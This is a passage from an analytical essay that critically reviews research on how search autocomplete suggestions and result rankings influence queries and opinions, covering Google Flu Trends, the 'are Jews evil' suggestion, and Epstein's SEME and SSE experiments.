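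The gap between the groups also narrowed, from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last few. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the company's program learning from its own users, as its designers intended. The gap was smaller for queries with a longer history of searches, and the company kept the two groups' data separate, so one group's clicks could not improve the other's list.

In a one-day follow-up with 250,281 users, the company kept the outside suggestions but moved them down the list for one group. Clicks fell by 3.6%, more than half the 6.4% drop when it removed them.

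In *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion*, Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues (2014) analysed 1.6 million queries from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and found that people selected the second suggestion less than 40% as often as the first. As with clicks on search results, this must be partly because the engine puts the better suggestion first. People were most likely to take a suggestion after typing about half the query, and 38% of selections came just after the last letter of a word. Halfway through a query, a user has usually settled on a subject, so the list can mainly influence how the query ends.

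*An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion* recorded where people looked during search tasks, varying the quality of the rankings to separate its effect from that of position. People looked mostly at the top three suggestions regardless of the ranking's quality. Quality did affect how much they used autocomplete, which suggests that many of them check the first few suggestions for their query and keep typing if it isn't there. Someone who does this can have a strong position bias without accepting any suggestions.

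### The removal of "are Jews evil"

In December 2016 the Observer reported that Google was suggesting "are Jews evil" to people who had typed "are Jews", and Google removed the suggestion. *Hidden Hate* (Stephens-Davidowitz, 2019), a report for two British organisations that work against antisemitism, used Google's data on UK searches to compare the 12 months before the removal with the 12 months after. The share of questions about Jews that asked whether they were evil was about 10% lower after the removal. Stephens-Davidowitz concluded that the suggestion had led about 10% more people to ask the question.

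That may be roughly right, and it would mean that most of the people who asked needed no prompting from Google. But the comparison has no control group, and other things changed at the same time, most obviously press coverage. Elsewhere in the report, Stephens-Davidowitz shows that hostile searches tend to rise when Jewish subjects get attention. They rose by 79% in April 2018, mostly on the day after a widely reported meeting about antisemitism in the Labour Party, and by 30% after Israel won the Eurovision Song Contest. News stories about the "evil" suggestion probably sent some people to Google to try it. Any searches they made after the removal would have added to the later total and hidden part of the fall. Searches in the hours before it would have exaggerated the fall, though such a short burst would have to be very large to matter much in a year of data.

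Some of the decline might have happened even if Google had left the suggestion alone, because Stephens-Davidowitz's wider index of antisemitic searches was falling towards a low point by the time he wrote.

The 10% is also a fall in the phrase's share of questions about Jews. Google Trends, one of his two sources, gives only the relative popularity of searches. The report's summary says that 10% fewer people searched for the phrase, but the main text says that the phrase made up a smaller share of questions about Jews. If coverage had led people to ask 20% more questions about Jews, a 10% fall in the share would still mean 8% more searches for "are Jews evil".

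A better test would compare the phrase with a similar question, about another group, that Google still suggested, or with the same question in a country where Google had never suggested it. If the question became less common only where Google had removed the suggestion, that would be much stronger evidence that the suggestion had led people to type it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends was a public service that used Google searches to estimate how many people in the United States had flu. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and chose the 45 terms that matched best. According to *Forecasting and nowcasting* in *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, the service was appealing because search data was available immediately, while official figures from the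 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks to appear.

Google Flu Trends did badly in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it that year. The revised version then overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. It overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–2012 season, and at one point the following winter its estimate was more than double the CDC's. A simple forecast based on the CDC's earlier figures was more accurate.

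In 2014 the political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues argued that search behaviour is partly "cultivated by the service provider", and that Google had probably caused much of the problem by changing its search engine. In June 2011 the company announced that it was adding suggested searches to its results, which could prompt someone who had looked up flu to search for treatments as well. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would bring up possible diagnoses. Flu Trends assumed that a given level of flu always produced the same relative volume of searches. If Google prompted people to make more flu-related searches, the program's estimates would rise even if no more people were ill.

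The argument is good, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Google never published the 45 terms, so Lazer and colleagues used another Google tool to find searches that rose and fell with the official flu figures. Among these, searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely followed the errors in Flu Trends. The new features would encourage those searches, but worried people also make them during a bad flu season with heavy news coverage, which was the usual explanation for the errors. Lazer and colleagues replied that a media panic in one winter could not account for two years of high estimates, and that the revised program had coped with earlier scares. That makes news coverage unlikely to be the only cause, but it doesn't show that suggestions were the cause, since Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone.

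The dates partly support the theory. The run of high estimates began about two months after the June 2011 announcement. Google announced the symptom feature six months into the run, so that feature could have made the errors worse but could not have started them.

It is harder to judge whether suggestions could explain the size of Flu Trends' errors. Suggestions in the food-delivery trial changed most kinds of search by only 1% or 2%, far too little to produce an overshoot of 50%. But Fang and colleagues found that a suggestion can multiply searches for a specific phrase several times if few people would have typed it unprompted. Flu Trends relied on only 45 terms, so large changes in searches for a few of them might have been enough.

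Later accounts can make the explanation sound more settled than it was. Salganik notes in *Bit by Bit* that the cause is hard to diagnose because Google's algorithms are secret, but then writes that suggested searches "caused Google Flu Trends to overestimate flu prevalence". He also dates the suggestions for "fever" and "cough" to 2011, merging the two announcements. The later research he cites, by Yang, Santillana and Kou in 2015, produced better flu estimates by more careful methods, but it doesn't identify what had gone wrong with Google Flu Trends. To find that out, Google would have had to withhold the suggested searches from a random group of users and compare their flu searches with everyone else's.

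### How high is the acceptance rate?

None of these studies measured the acceptance rate as defined here, but they give some idea of its size. In the food-delivery trial, users without the extra recommendations made an average of 13.3 searches through autocomplete and typed 7.7 in full, so about 63% of their searches came from the autocomplete list. The acceptance rate in that app can be no higher than that and is probably far lower, because the 63% includes searches where people used the list to save keystrokes.

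Fang and colleagues' trial allows a closer estimate of how often people accept suggestions. Everyone in it made at least one general search on the first day, and the tool added about 5 suggested searches per 100 people. People therefore accepted a suggestion from the set around 5% of the time, and any single suggestion less often. But these suggestions appeared after a search, and people may be more willing to accept one while they are still typing.

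The 2016 removal suggests a similar range of acceptance rates, if the suggestion caused the whole difference. If 10% of questions about Jews before the removal were about whether they were evil, and that share then fell by a tenth, to 9%, an acceptance rate of about 1% would produce the change. If the share had started at 50% and also fallen by a tenth, the rate would be about 9%. Both figures would be too low if some people kept asking the question after the removal because the suggestion had influenced them.

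The 20% used in the model of lock-in is therefore probably too high for a typical suggestion. With two completions and an acceptance rate of 5%, the top one would lose its place once fewer than about 47% of users would type it unprompted, so lock-in would hardly matter. But most prefixes have many possible completions, each with a small share of searches, and there even a low acceptance rate can cause lock-in. If 1% of users would type the top suggestion unprompted and another 5% accept it, it gets about 6% of the searches in the log. A rival that 5% of users would type unprompted gets slightly less than 5%, so the top suggestion keeps its place even though five times as many people would have chosen the rival.

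It is uncertain whether any of these figures apply to health or politics, where they could be too high or too low. A voter with firm opinions may ignore a suggestion that doesn't fit them, whereas someone ordering dinner risks little by trying one. But Fang and colleagues found that their tool helped most where products were hard to search for, and a person with an unfamiliar symptom may be like a shopper who wants cordless headphones but has never heard of Bluetooth. A shopper also finds out fairly soon whether the purchase was good, and the platform can learn from returns and ratings. There is often no such correction when someone follows a suggestion to a false rumour about a politician. Lei and colleagues' trial did include health searches (their example query is "covid"), but its main estimates average them with searches on every other subject.

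## How the order of search results shifts opinions

The shopping trials showed that suggestions can change what people type, but the researchers did not ask shoppers about their beliefs. The best-known experiments on belief concern the next stage of a search, when the engine ranks the pages. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that undecided voters move towards a candidate when pages favouring that candidate come first. This shift is called the *search engine manipulation effect*, or SEME. Epstein reprinted the paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to the US Senate.

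The experiments are good evidence that the order of search results can shift opinions in the laboratory. But the effect is smaller than the headline percentages suggest, and smaller still when people already know the candidates.

### The original experiments

For each of their first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 people in San Diego and asked them about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. They chose a foreign election so that participants would have no settled opinions. Participants' average familiarity with the candidates was 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

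Participants first read a short biography of each candidate, rated both, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which offered 30 real search results on five pages. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the order differed between three randomly assigned groups. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, the second saw the reverse, and the third saw an order that favoured neither. After searching, participants rated the candidates and voted again. Neither they nor the assistants supervising them knew which group they were in.

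In the second experiment, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one result for the other candidate into fourth place on the first page. In the third, they put it in third place. The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people across the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 voters whom the paper describes as undecided. Each ranking favoured one of the three main candidates, Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral group. These participants knew the candidates well; their average familiarity ratings were between 7.7 and 8.5.

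The paper's main measure is *vote manipulation power*, or VMP. Let x be the number of people who, before searching, would vote for the candidate their ranking favours, and let x′ be the number afterwards, adding the biased groups together. Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

In the first experiment, 8 people in the pro-Gillard group chose Gillard before the search and 23 in the pro-Abbott group chose Abbott, so x was 31. After the search, these numbers were 22 and 24, so x′ was 46. Dividing the increase of 15 by 31 gives a VMP of 48.4%.

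| Experiment | Participants | VMP | Support for the favoured candidate, before and after | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 46% → 68% | 25% |
| 2. San Diego, mild disguise | 102 | 63.3% | 44% → 72% | 15% |
| 3. San Diego, stronger disguise | 102 | 36.7% | 44% → 60% | 0% |
| 4. United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 50% → 69% | 8.6% |
| 5. India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 34% → 37% | 0.5% |

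The last column probably understates how many people noticed the bias. To avoid suggesting it to participants, Epstein and Robertson asked only whether something about the rankings had "bothered" them, then looked for words such as "biased" or "slanted" in their comments. Someone who saw the bias and didn't mind it would count as unaware, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

They also found that people who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate. In the fourth experiment, the VMP was 45.0% for those who noticed and 36.3% for the rest. But only 120 people in the biased groups noticed, and the margins of error overlap. In the Indian experiment, only ten people noticed.

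### What a shift of 39% means

VMP is a relative change. If 50 people in 100 support a candidate at the start, a VMP of 39% means that the candidate gains about 20 supporters (39% of 50), for a total of about 70. It does not mean that 39 people in 100 change sides, which would bring the total to 89.

Epstein's publications can lead readers into this mistake. The 2015 paper at one point describes VMP as "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed". *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), by the same research group, summarises the original result as a shift in "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". If half of a group already supports the favoured candidate, a VMP of 80% means 40 of every 100 people in the group change sides.

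In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticises VMP for adding up the gains of rival candidates when a real manipulator would help only one, and shows that it can exceed 100%. She is right that the measure misleads readers, but it also adds up the candidates' starting support, so it amounts to an average relative gain. Any relative gain can exceed 100%. A candidate who goes from 200 supporters to 420, as in Zweig's example, has gained 110%.

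Her complaint that the researchers made too little use of their neutral groups has more substance. In the fourth experiment, the biased rankings increased Gillard's support by 25 percentage points and Abbott's by only 13, but the neutral group also moved 6 points towards Gillard. After adjusting for that movement, the rankings added about 18 points to Gillard's support and 19 to Abbott's, which is a large effect for a few minutes of searching.

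The Indian result is much smaller. Support for the favoured candidates rose from 728 people to 805, a gain of 77, or 3.6% of the 2,150 participants. Zweig puts the range at 2–4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. The shift is unlikely to be chance, because each candidate gained between 16 and 32 votes in the group whose ranking favoured him, and in the other groups he either lost votes or gained one.

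Epstein and Robertson also report a higher figure for India, 19.8%, after removing 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argue that a search engine could identify such people and not show them biased rankings. But removing everyone who moves away from the favoured candidate will produce a positive result even if people change their minds at random.

The often-quoted 80% comes from moderate Republicans in the online American experiment, not from India, as Zweig mistakenly says. The researchers looked at many overlapping groups, defined by traits such as party, sex, income and state, and some were bound to have unusually high figures by chance. Zweig compares this to throwing a fair die until a long run of sixes comes up.

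### Warning people about the ranking

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with the 2015 British election, using pages about David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The 3,600 participants were mostly American. Among the third who saw no warning, the VMP was 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022) reported 44.1% from a similar test.

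Another third saw a banner above the results saying that the ranking favoured a particular candidate, and their VMP was 22.1%. The rest saw the banner and a label next to each result showing which candidate it favoured, and their VMP was 13.8%. A favoured candidate who started with 50 supporters in 100 would end up with about 70 without a warning, 61 with the banner, and 57 with the banner and labels.

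The labels seem to have worked partly by changing what people read. Participants could see that the list switched sides at the sixteenth result, and they clicked on results near that point more often than people without labels did. Bias was mentioned by 21.5% of participants who saw the banner alone and 23.4% of those who saw labels, so the labels' extra benefit probably did not come from making more people aware of the bias.

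Epstein and colleagues report that the effect disappeared only when the list alternated between the candidates. This is almost true by definition, because an alternating list favours no candidate.

Alternation would also be hard to apply outside the laboratory, because someone has to decide what the two sides are and which side each page takes. The warnings have the same problem, and one that names the wrong candidate could do harm. They were accurate in the experiment because human raters had judged every page in advance. The researchers proposed a browser extension that would detect bias automatically, but also cited work in which people trained to spot biased language were right less than 60% of the time.

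### Other topics and repeated searches

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the same design to three subjects other than elections. They admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the subject. They again measured the relative increase in the number of people choosing the favoured view.

| Question | Participants | Relative increase | Increase in percentage points | Noticed the bias |
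|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is artificial intelligence useful or dangerous? | 378 | 25.0% | 13 | 38% |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 394 | 30.9% | 15 | 50% |
| Are people born gay or do they choose to be? | 365 | 17.8% | 10 | 29% |

The effect was smallest for sexual orientation, where participants rated their familiarity with the arguments at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 3 or 4 for the other topics. Three topics are too few to establish a pattern, but in the fourth experiment of 2015, the VMP was also lower for people who said they knew more about the candidates (19.3%) than for those who knew little (38.7%).

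Many participants also noticed the bias, which the researchers had not tried to disguise. The claim that almost nobody notices it applies to lists with a result favoring the other side near the top.

Epstein and Li collected their data in March 2016 and argued in 2024 that search engines had changed little since. That is no longer a safe assumption now that Google can put an AI-written summary above the results.

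All these experiments measured the effect of a single search session. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested the effect of seeing several rankings with the same slant. Their data came from 528 undecided American voters, recruited in May 2016, who searched through pages about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The VMP was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three.

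Even after three searches, this figure is well below the 37–39% that a single search produced with unfamiliar foreign candidates. Participants rated their familiarity with both Trump and Clinton at about 8 out of 10.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that the effects of repeated exposure add up, since real users might see biased results hundreds of times. But the second search added 5.9 points and the third only 2.4. Each gain was about two-fifths of the one before. If that continued, the total would level off at about 24%, and a candidate who started with 50 supporters in 100 would end with 62. Three measurements are too few to establish such a curve, and the researchers had not registered their methods in advance. Still, the figures fit an effect that levels off better than one that keeps growing.

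### A test that found no effect of order

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) separated two explanations for SEME in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. People might give more weight to the results they see first, even if they also read the other side. Or they might adopt the majority view among the pages they read, and order would matter because most people do not read far down the list.

The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They recruited people with mild views on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Each participant saw a single page of ten results, five on each side. The most biased version put all five results for one side first, while the least biased version mixed the two sides.

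Among the 364 participants analysed, attitudes changed by an average of about one point on a seven-point scale, and 70% of participants moved by at least a point. The amount of change did not differ clearly between the rankings. In a second analysis, which weighed the evidence for and against an effect, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the ranking made no difference as if it did.

This apparent failure to replicate may reflect several differences between the experiments. Both kinds of study avoided people with strong opinions, but an American who has never heard of Tony Abbott has much less to base an opinion on than someone with a mild opinion about zoos, and may be easier to persuade.

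Opposing views were also much easier to find in the study by Draws and colleagues, which showed all ten titles and summaries on one page. People opened 2.3 results on average, and about 15% clicked on each of the lower five, which implies that those five received roughly a third of all clicks. Even in the most biased version, many people would have read something from both sides. In the undisguised version of Epstein and Robertson's experiment, the whole first page favoured one candidate, and the results supporting the opponent came near the end of a list of 30.

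The most serious problem is how Draws and colleagues measured the outcome. They had planned to record the direction of each change in opinion but switched to its size alone, because half of the lists favoured each side and the changes might have cancelled out. Suppose that a mixed list moves half of its readers one point one way and half one point the other way, while a biased list moves everyone one point towards the favoured side. The average size of the change is one point in both cases, so this analysis would find no difference, even though only the biased list shifted the average opinion. They could have avoided both problems by recording whether each change was towards or away from the favoured side.

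The null result is therefore only weak evidence against SEME. But the researchers' further analysis supports the second explanation, that people adopt the majority view among the pages they examine. They had not planned that analysis, so it needs confirmation. The alert experiment also fits the second explanation, since people who saw labels read further down the list and their opinions shifted less.

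Epstein prefers an explanation based on trust. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is usually at the top, so people learn to believe the top results even when a question has no single answer. In one experiment his group put the answers to simple questions at random places in the list, and biased political results then had less influence. Participants may have stopped trusting the top results, or they may have learned to read further down.

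Which explanation is right makes no difference to someone who never goes past the first few results, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If people follow the majority of what they read, a search engine could prevent much of the effect by putting both sides on the first page, without having to alternate them strictly.

### From the laboratory to an election

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn in a two-candidate race with the formula

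W = i × u × VMP

where i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 voters are online and 80 of those are undecided, split evenly between two candidates. A VMP of 25% turns 40 supporters of the favoured candidate into 50 and leaves the opponent with 30. Only ten people have changed sides, but the margin has moved by 20 votes, or 2% of the electorate.

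The example shows that the formula works when undecided voters start out evenly divided, although Zweig rejects it because of how VMP combines the candidates. VMP is then twice the share of people who change sides, which matches the change in the margin because each of them moves it by two votes.

The doubtful input to this calculation is the vote manipulation power (VMP). Epstein and Robertson say that nearly 25% of national elections end with a margin below 3%. With the same internet access and share of undecided voters, overturning a 3% margin would take a VMP of 37.5%. The online experiment found a VMP that high, but its American participants were judging Australian politicians they had never heard of. The 10.6% VMP found in India would move the margin by less than 1%, and even this assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased results.

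Real voters also talk to friends, watch television and see the other side's advertising, all of which can weaken a search engine's influence. The Indian participants were in the middle of a campaign, which may be another reason the effect was smaller.

People also write their own queries. In the British experiment, everyone had the same query, which named both candidates. Someone who searches for one candidate's tax plans, or for a scandal about the other, has already influenced which side the results will favour. Zweig doubted that any natural question would bring up a single list of pages about rival candidates.

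It is also unclear how long the changes last. Participants voted again as soon as they had finished searching. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be temporary and that changes of this kind sometimes last only hours. Epstein and Li did not measure long-term effects either. A follow-up survey a few weeks later would be a simple way to find out.

None of these experiments examined whether Google has favoured a candidate. Epstein's public statements have sometimes blurred the difference between what Google has done and what it could do. Soon after the 2015 paper appeared, Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, quoted him as saying that Google had "the power, right now, to flip upwards of 25 percent" of national elections. In an essay for ProMarket, he wrote that the company "has likely been determining the outcomes" of the same share. Supporting the second claim would require evidence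 about Google's actual rankings and the votes they changed, which an experiment with a mock search engine cannot provide.

Google denies the accusation. In a reply published by Politico in 2015, Amit Singhal, then its head of search, wrote that the company had never re-ranked results on any topic to manipulate users' opinions. Epstein argues that influence does not require intent. He and Li say that algorithms cause most of these shifts in opinion without human guidance, because a ranking will nearly always favour one point of view. This reasonably answers a denial of deliberate manipulation, but it is a different accusation from rigging elections. In 2025, Epstein and colleagues wrote that whether search results have a political bias was beyond the scope of their paper.

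Robertson later studied real searches with a separate team in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search* (Nature, 2023). The study recorded what volunteers saw and clicked on around the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They chose news sources that were more partisan, in line with their own politics, than the ones Google showed them. This suggests that in ordinary use, people's existing views strongly influence what they read. The study didn't measure whether the results changed anyone's mind, and undecided voters, who matter most for SEME, may behave differently from committed ones.

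Epstein and Robertson also proposed a loop between rankings and opinions, which they called a "digital bandwagon effect". Rankings depend partly on how popular websites are, so a candidate who gains supporters may rise in the results and then gain more. They built a mathematical model of this loop but described it as highly conjectural and not yet verifiable. Their experiments support the step from rankings to opinions, at least for people who know little about the subject. They did not test whether people who changed their minds would then search or click in ways that raised the candidate's pages. Fortunato and colleagues analysed website traffic in 2006 and found that popular sites gained much less from search engines than a simple loop predicted, which is a reason to expect the step from opinions back to rankings to be weaker than the model assumes.

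## How suggestions and the wording of a query shift opinions

In the ranking experiments, everyone started from the same query. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own queries, sometimes with help from a suggestion, and the query largely determines what they read next. A suggestion might therefore change someone's opinion by leading them to one-sided results. Simply reading the suggestion might also change their opinion, even if they never click it.

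Experiments show that one-sided search results can change opinions, but provide almost no evidence that reading a suggestion does. Robert Epstein's group has claimed a much larger effect than its data support. Other research suggests that people also get one-sided results without suggestions, because their beliefs influence how they word their queries.

### Which suggestions people choose

Epstein became more interested in search suggestions after a June 2016 video accused Google of hiding unflattering ones about Hillary Clinton. Yahoo's suggestions for "hillary clinton is" included "hillary clinton is a liar", while Google offered only "winning" and "awesome". Google denied favouring any candidate. Epstein and his colleagues tried to measure the effect such a difference could have on voters, which they called the *search suggestion effect* (SSE).

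Epstein attached the fullest account, a manuscript on five experiments, to his 2023 Senate testimony. dblp's index of *Computers in Human Behavior, Volume 160* (2024) lists the journal version.

The first four experiments measured only which suggestions people said they would choose. In the first, participants imagined that they had googled Tim Kaine, who was running for vice president alongside Clinton, or his opponent Mike Pence. One list of suggestions for each man included his name followed by "scandal", and another had "office" instead. Participants picked the suggestion they would be most likely to click or typed a search of their own, but no search followed.

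| Experiment | Participants | Negative suggestion | Share choosing it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 609 | "scandal" | 41.6% | 7.2% for "office" |
| 2 | 1,126 | "scandal", in varying positions | 45.0% | 2.6 times the control suggestions |
| 3 | 542 | "suicide" | 45% | 10% for a neutral or positive word |
| 4 | 302 | "execution" or "racism" | 37% | 14% for a neutral or positive word |

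People clearly preferred the negative suggestions. But Epstein's most striking figure, that undecided voters chose them 14.8 times as often as the control suggestions, is based on 57 choices against 4. Four more choices of "office" would have halved it. The figures are also inconsistent. The manuscript lists 155 undecided voters, who would have made 310 choices from lists containing "scandal". The 57 choices would then be 18% of the total, but the manuscript reports 51.8%, which would fit about 55 voters.

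It is also unclear whether people chose these suggestions because they were negative. In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers asked about Donald Trump's grandfather, Frederick. "Suicide" competed with words such as "fashion" and "holiday" (Epstein's examples), and Frederick Trump's suicide sounds more worth reading about than his holiday. The researchers matched the words for how common and exciting they were, but not for how interesting they were after his name.

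The manuscript also doesn't show how many people would have searched for a scandal anyway. Participants who saw "office" could type their own search, so the number who typed "scandal" would have provided an estimate, but the manuscript doesn't report that number. Still, the results make Djoerd Hiemstra's worry about shocking suggestions more plausible.

Participants' choices also varied with their political loyalties. In the second experiment, liberals chose the scandal suggestion 48.7% of the time for Pence, the conservative, and 30.0% for Kaine. Conservatives chose it 24.0% of the time for Pence and 51.0% for Kaine. The same lists could therefore lead the two groups to opposite kinds of information.

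In the second experiment, participants also chose "scandal" more often the higher it was on the list, and nearly half chose it when it came first. In the fourth experiment, by contrast, people shown lists of eight suggestions chose the negative one 23% of the time on average but only 8% of the time when it came first.

In Epstein's fourth experiment, people chose the negative suggestion 51% of the time from a list of two, 39% from a list of four and 23% from a list of eight, so someone who wanted clicks on it should show two. Longer lists made people slightly more likely to choose some suggestion instead of typing (70%, 75% and 84%). Epstein concluded that four suggestions is the best number for controlling what people search for, and pointed out that Google usually showed four on computers between 2010 and 2017. His figures do not support that conclusion. He chose four by plotting both trends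 on the same scale and finding where they overlap, which is a compromise between getting people to click the negative suggestion and getting them to click any suggestion.

### The final experiment

The fifth experiment added search results and questions about votes. It used the same mock search engine and Australian election as the original ranking experiments, and excluded Americans who knew much about either candidate.

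One group went straight to a page of biased results. The other three groups saw a candidate's name in the search box and had to click one of four suggestions below it. A positive suggestion brought up results with pages favouring that candidate first. A negative one brought up the same results in reverse order, so pages favouring the opponent came first. Participants voted before and after reading the results.

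*The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018) reported on 661 people, and the later manuscript reports on 340. These appear to be separate runs of the same experiment, because Epstein, Mohr and Martinez say in the 2018 paper that they had submitted their summary by 19 September 2017, the day data collection for the manuscript began.

The table gives the relative change in support for the favoured candidate or, in the groups with suggestions, for the candidate in the search box. It also shows where a candidate who started with 50% would end up.

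| Suggestions shown | 2018 version | 50% becomes | Later manuscript | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +37.1% | 69% | +39.6% | 70% |
| Four positive | +35.6% | 68% | +48.9% | 74% |
| Three positive, one negative | +1.8% | 51% | −7.5% | 46% |
| Four negative | −43.4% | 28% | −40.5% | 30% |

The most lopsided result in either version is about 74/26, but both conclude that manipulating suggestions can turn a 50/50 split among undecided people into 90/10. Epstein's ProMarket essay added that this could happen "after just one search".

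### Where the 90/10 split comes from

The percentages are vote manipulation power, the relative measure from the ranking experiments, which equals the winning margin when voters start out evenly divided.

In 2018, Epstein and colleagues added the 35.6% gain from four positive suggestions to the 43.4% loss from four negative ones and treated the total, 79%, as a winning margin of almost 80 points, or 90 to 10. But the two figures are margins from separate groups of voters. The group shown positive suggestions favoured the candidate in the search box by 68 to 32, and the group shown negative ones favoured the opponent by 72 to 28.

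Suppose a search engine used both methods to help candidate A. Half of the voters look up A and see only praise, and the other half look up B and see only attacks. A gets 68% of the votes in the first group and 72% in the second, or about 70% overall. A's combined margin is the average of the margins in the two groups, 39.5 points.

Adding them would make more sense if every voter looked up both candidates, but the split would not reach 90/10 even if the second search worked as well as the first. A search for A would raise A's support to 67.8% and leave B with 32.2%. Attacks on B would then take away 43.4% of B's remaining support, leaving B with 18.2% and making the final split about 82/18.

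The second search would probably have less effect than the first. Epstein et al. (2024) showed people similarly biased content on three mock platforms in turn, and the relative gain in support was 42.4% after one platform, 56.5% after two and 66.7% after three. Starting from 50%, support would rise to 71%, 78% and 83%.

The manuscript's calculation is stranger because it adds 48.9%, from the group shown four positive suggestions, to 39.6%, from the group shown none. Both groups moved towards the candidate favoured by the search results, and the second group's shift cannot be an effect of suggestions it never saw. This may have been a mistake, since the 2018 method gives nearly the same total (48.9 + 40.5 = 89.4).

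A fairer test of hiding a negative suggestion compares the group shown four positive suggestions with the group shown three positive and one negative. If support started at 50%, the 2018 version's results would put it at 68% with the negative suggestion hidden and 51% with it showing. The later version's results would put it at 74% and 46%. These differences of 17 and 28 points are large enough to matter, even though neither version's results produce a 90/10 split.

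### The suggestion or the results?

Even those differences may have come from the search results rather than the text of the suggestions. The suggestion people clicked determined which results they saw, and earlier experiments had already shown that biased results shift votes.

The change in the mixed group is about what the search results alone would produce. In 2018, more than 40% of the group clicked the negative suggestion. If 40% saw results that reduced the candidate's support by 43.4% and 60% saw results that raised it by 35.6%, the overall gain would be about 4%. If 45% clicked the negative suggestion, the gain would be about zero. The actual gain was 1.8%. In the later run, the same calculation gives a gain of 8.5%, but support actually fell by 7.5%. With only 84 people in the group, that difference is about six votes.

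Only one comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reading suggestions. People with no suggestions and people with four positive ones saw results with the same bias, so any difference between them should come from the suggestions. In 2018 the gains were almost equal, at 37.1% and 35.6%. In the later run the gain was higher with suggestions, but the groups had only 83 and 91 members, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reading positive suggestions seems to have added little. Reading an accusation might have a larger effect, and the researchers could have tested this by showing people different suggestions followed by identical, balanced results.

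The experiment also makes suggestions look more powerful than they probably are in real searches. Participants had to click a suggestion, so the acceptance rate was 100%, while the shopping trials pointed to a rate nearer 5%. A negative query also always led to pages favouring the opponent, whereas a real search for a candidate's "scandal" might bring up a newspaper's account of why the accusation was false.

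Epstein's claim that nobody notices this kind of manipulation has no support here either. In the later run, 37% of people who saw suggestions and 41% of those who didn't appeared to notice that the search results were biased. The researchers say this is because they did not try to disguise the bias. They did not ask whether people noticed bias in the suggestions.

The manuscript estimates that biased suggestions and results could have moved between 1.48 and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. It assumes that between 3.7 and 5 million undecided voters would click on a suggestion and that 40% of them would change sides. But a relative gain of 40% from an even split raises support from 50% to 70%, so only 20% of voters change sides, and the estimate should be half as large even if every other assumption is right. Epstein and colleagues measured a gain of only 14.3% after one search with biased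 results about Clinton and Trump. At that rate, about 7% of these voters, or roughly 300,000 people, would change sides.

Epstein told the Daily Caller News Foundation that his group had probably measured the upper limit of the effect, but added that repeated exposure makes it larger. No other research group appears to have published a replication of the SSE experiments.

### How people word their own queries

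Someone who thinks coffee is bad for you might search for "caffeine health risks" without any prompting, and find many. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) call such a query *directionally narrow* because it leans towards one answer. In the *narrow search effect* they describe, people's beliefs influence their queries, and the results then match those beliefs too closely to change them much. They tested the effect in 21 studies (14 preregistered) with 9,906 participants.

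To test the first part, they asked 768 people what they believed about six topics and what Google query they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. Most didn't lean either way, and the share that did ranged from 9% for queries about future crime rates to 34% for queries about the economic impact of coronavirus.

To test the second part, they randomly assigned 1,658 people in six studies to search Google for one of two opposing queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions. In a separate study, 774 people read a reply from ChatGPT 3.5 to one of these queries on four of the topics. The last two columns of the table show the gap in opinion between the two groups, in standard deviations.

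| Topic | Correlation of belief with query | Gap after Google | Gap after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and health | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Bitcoin and society | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

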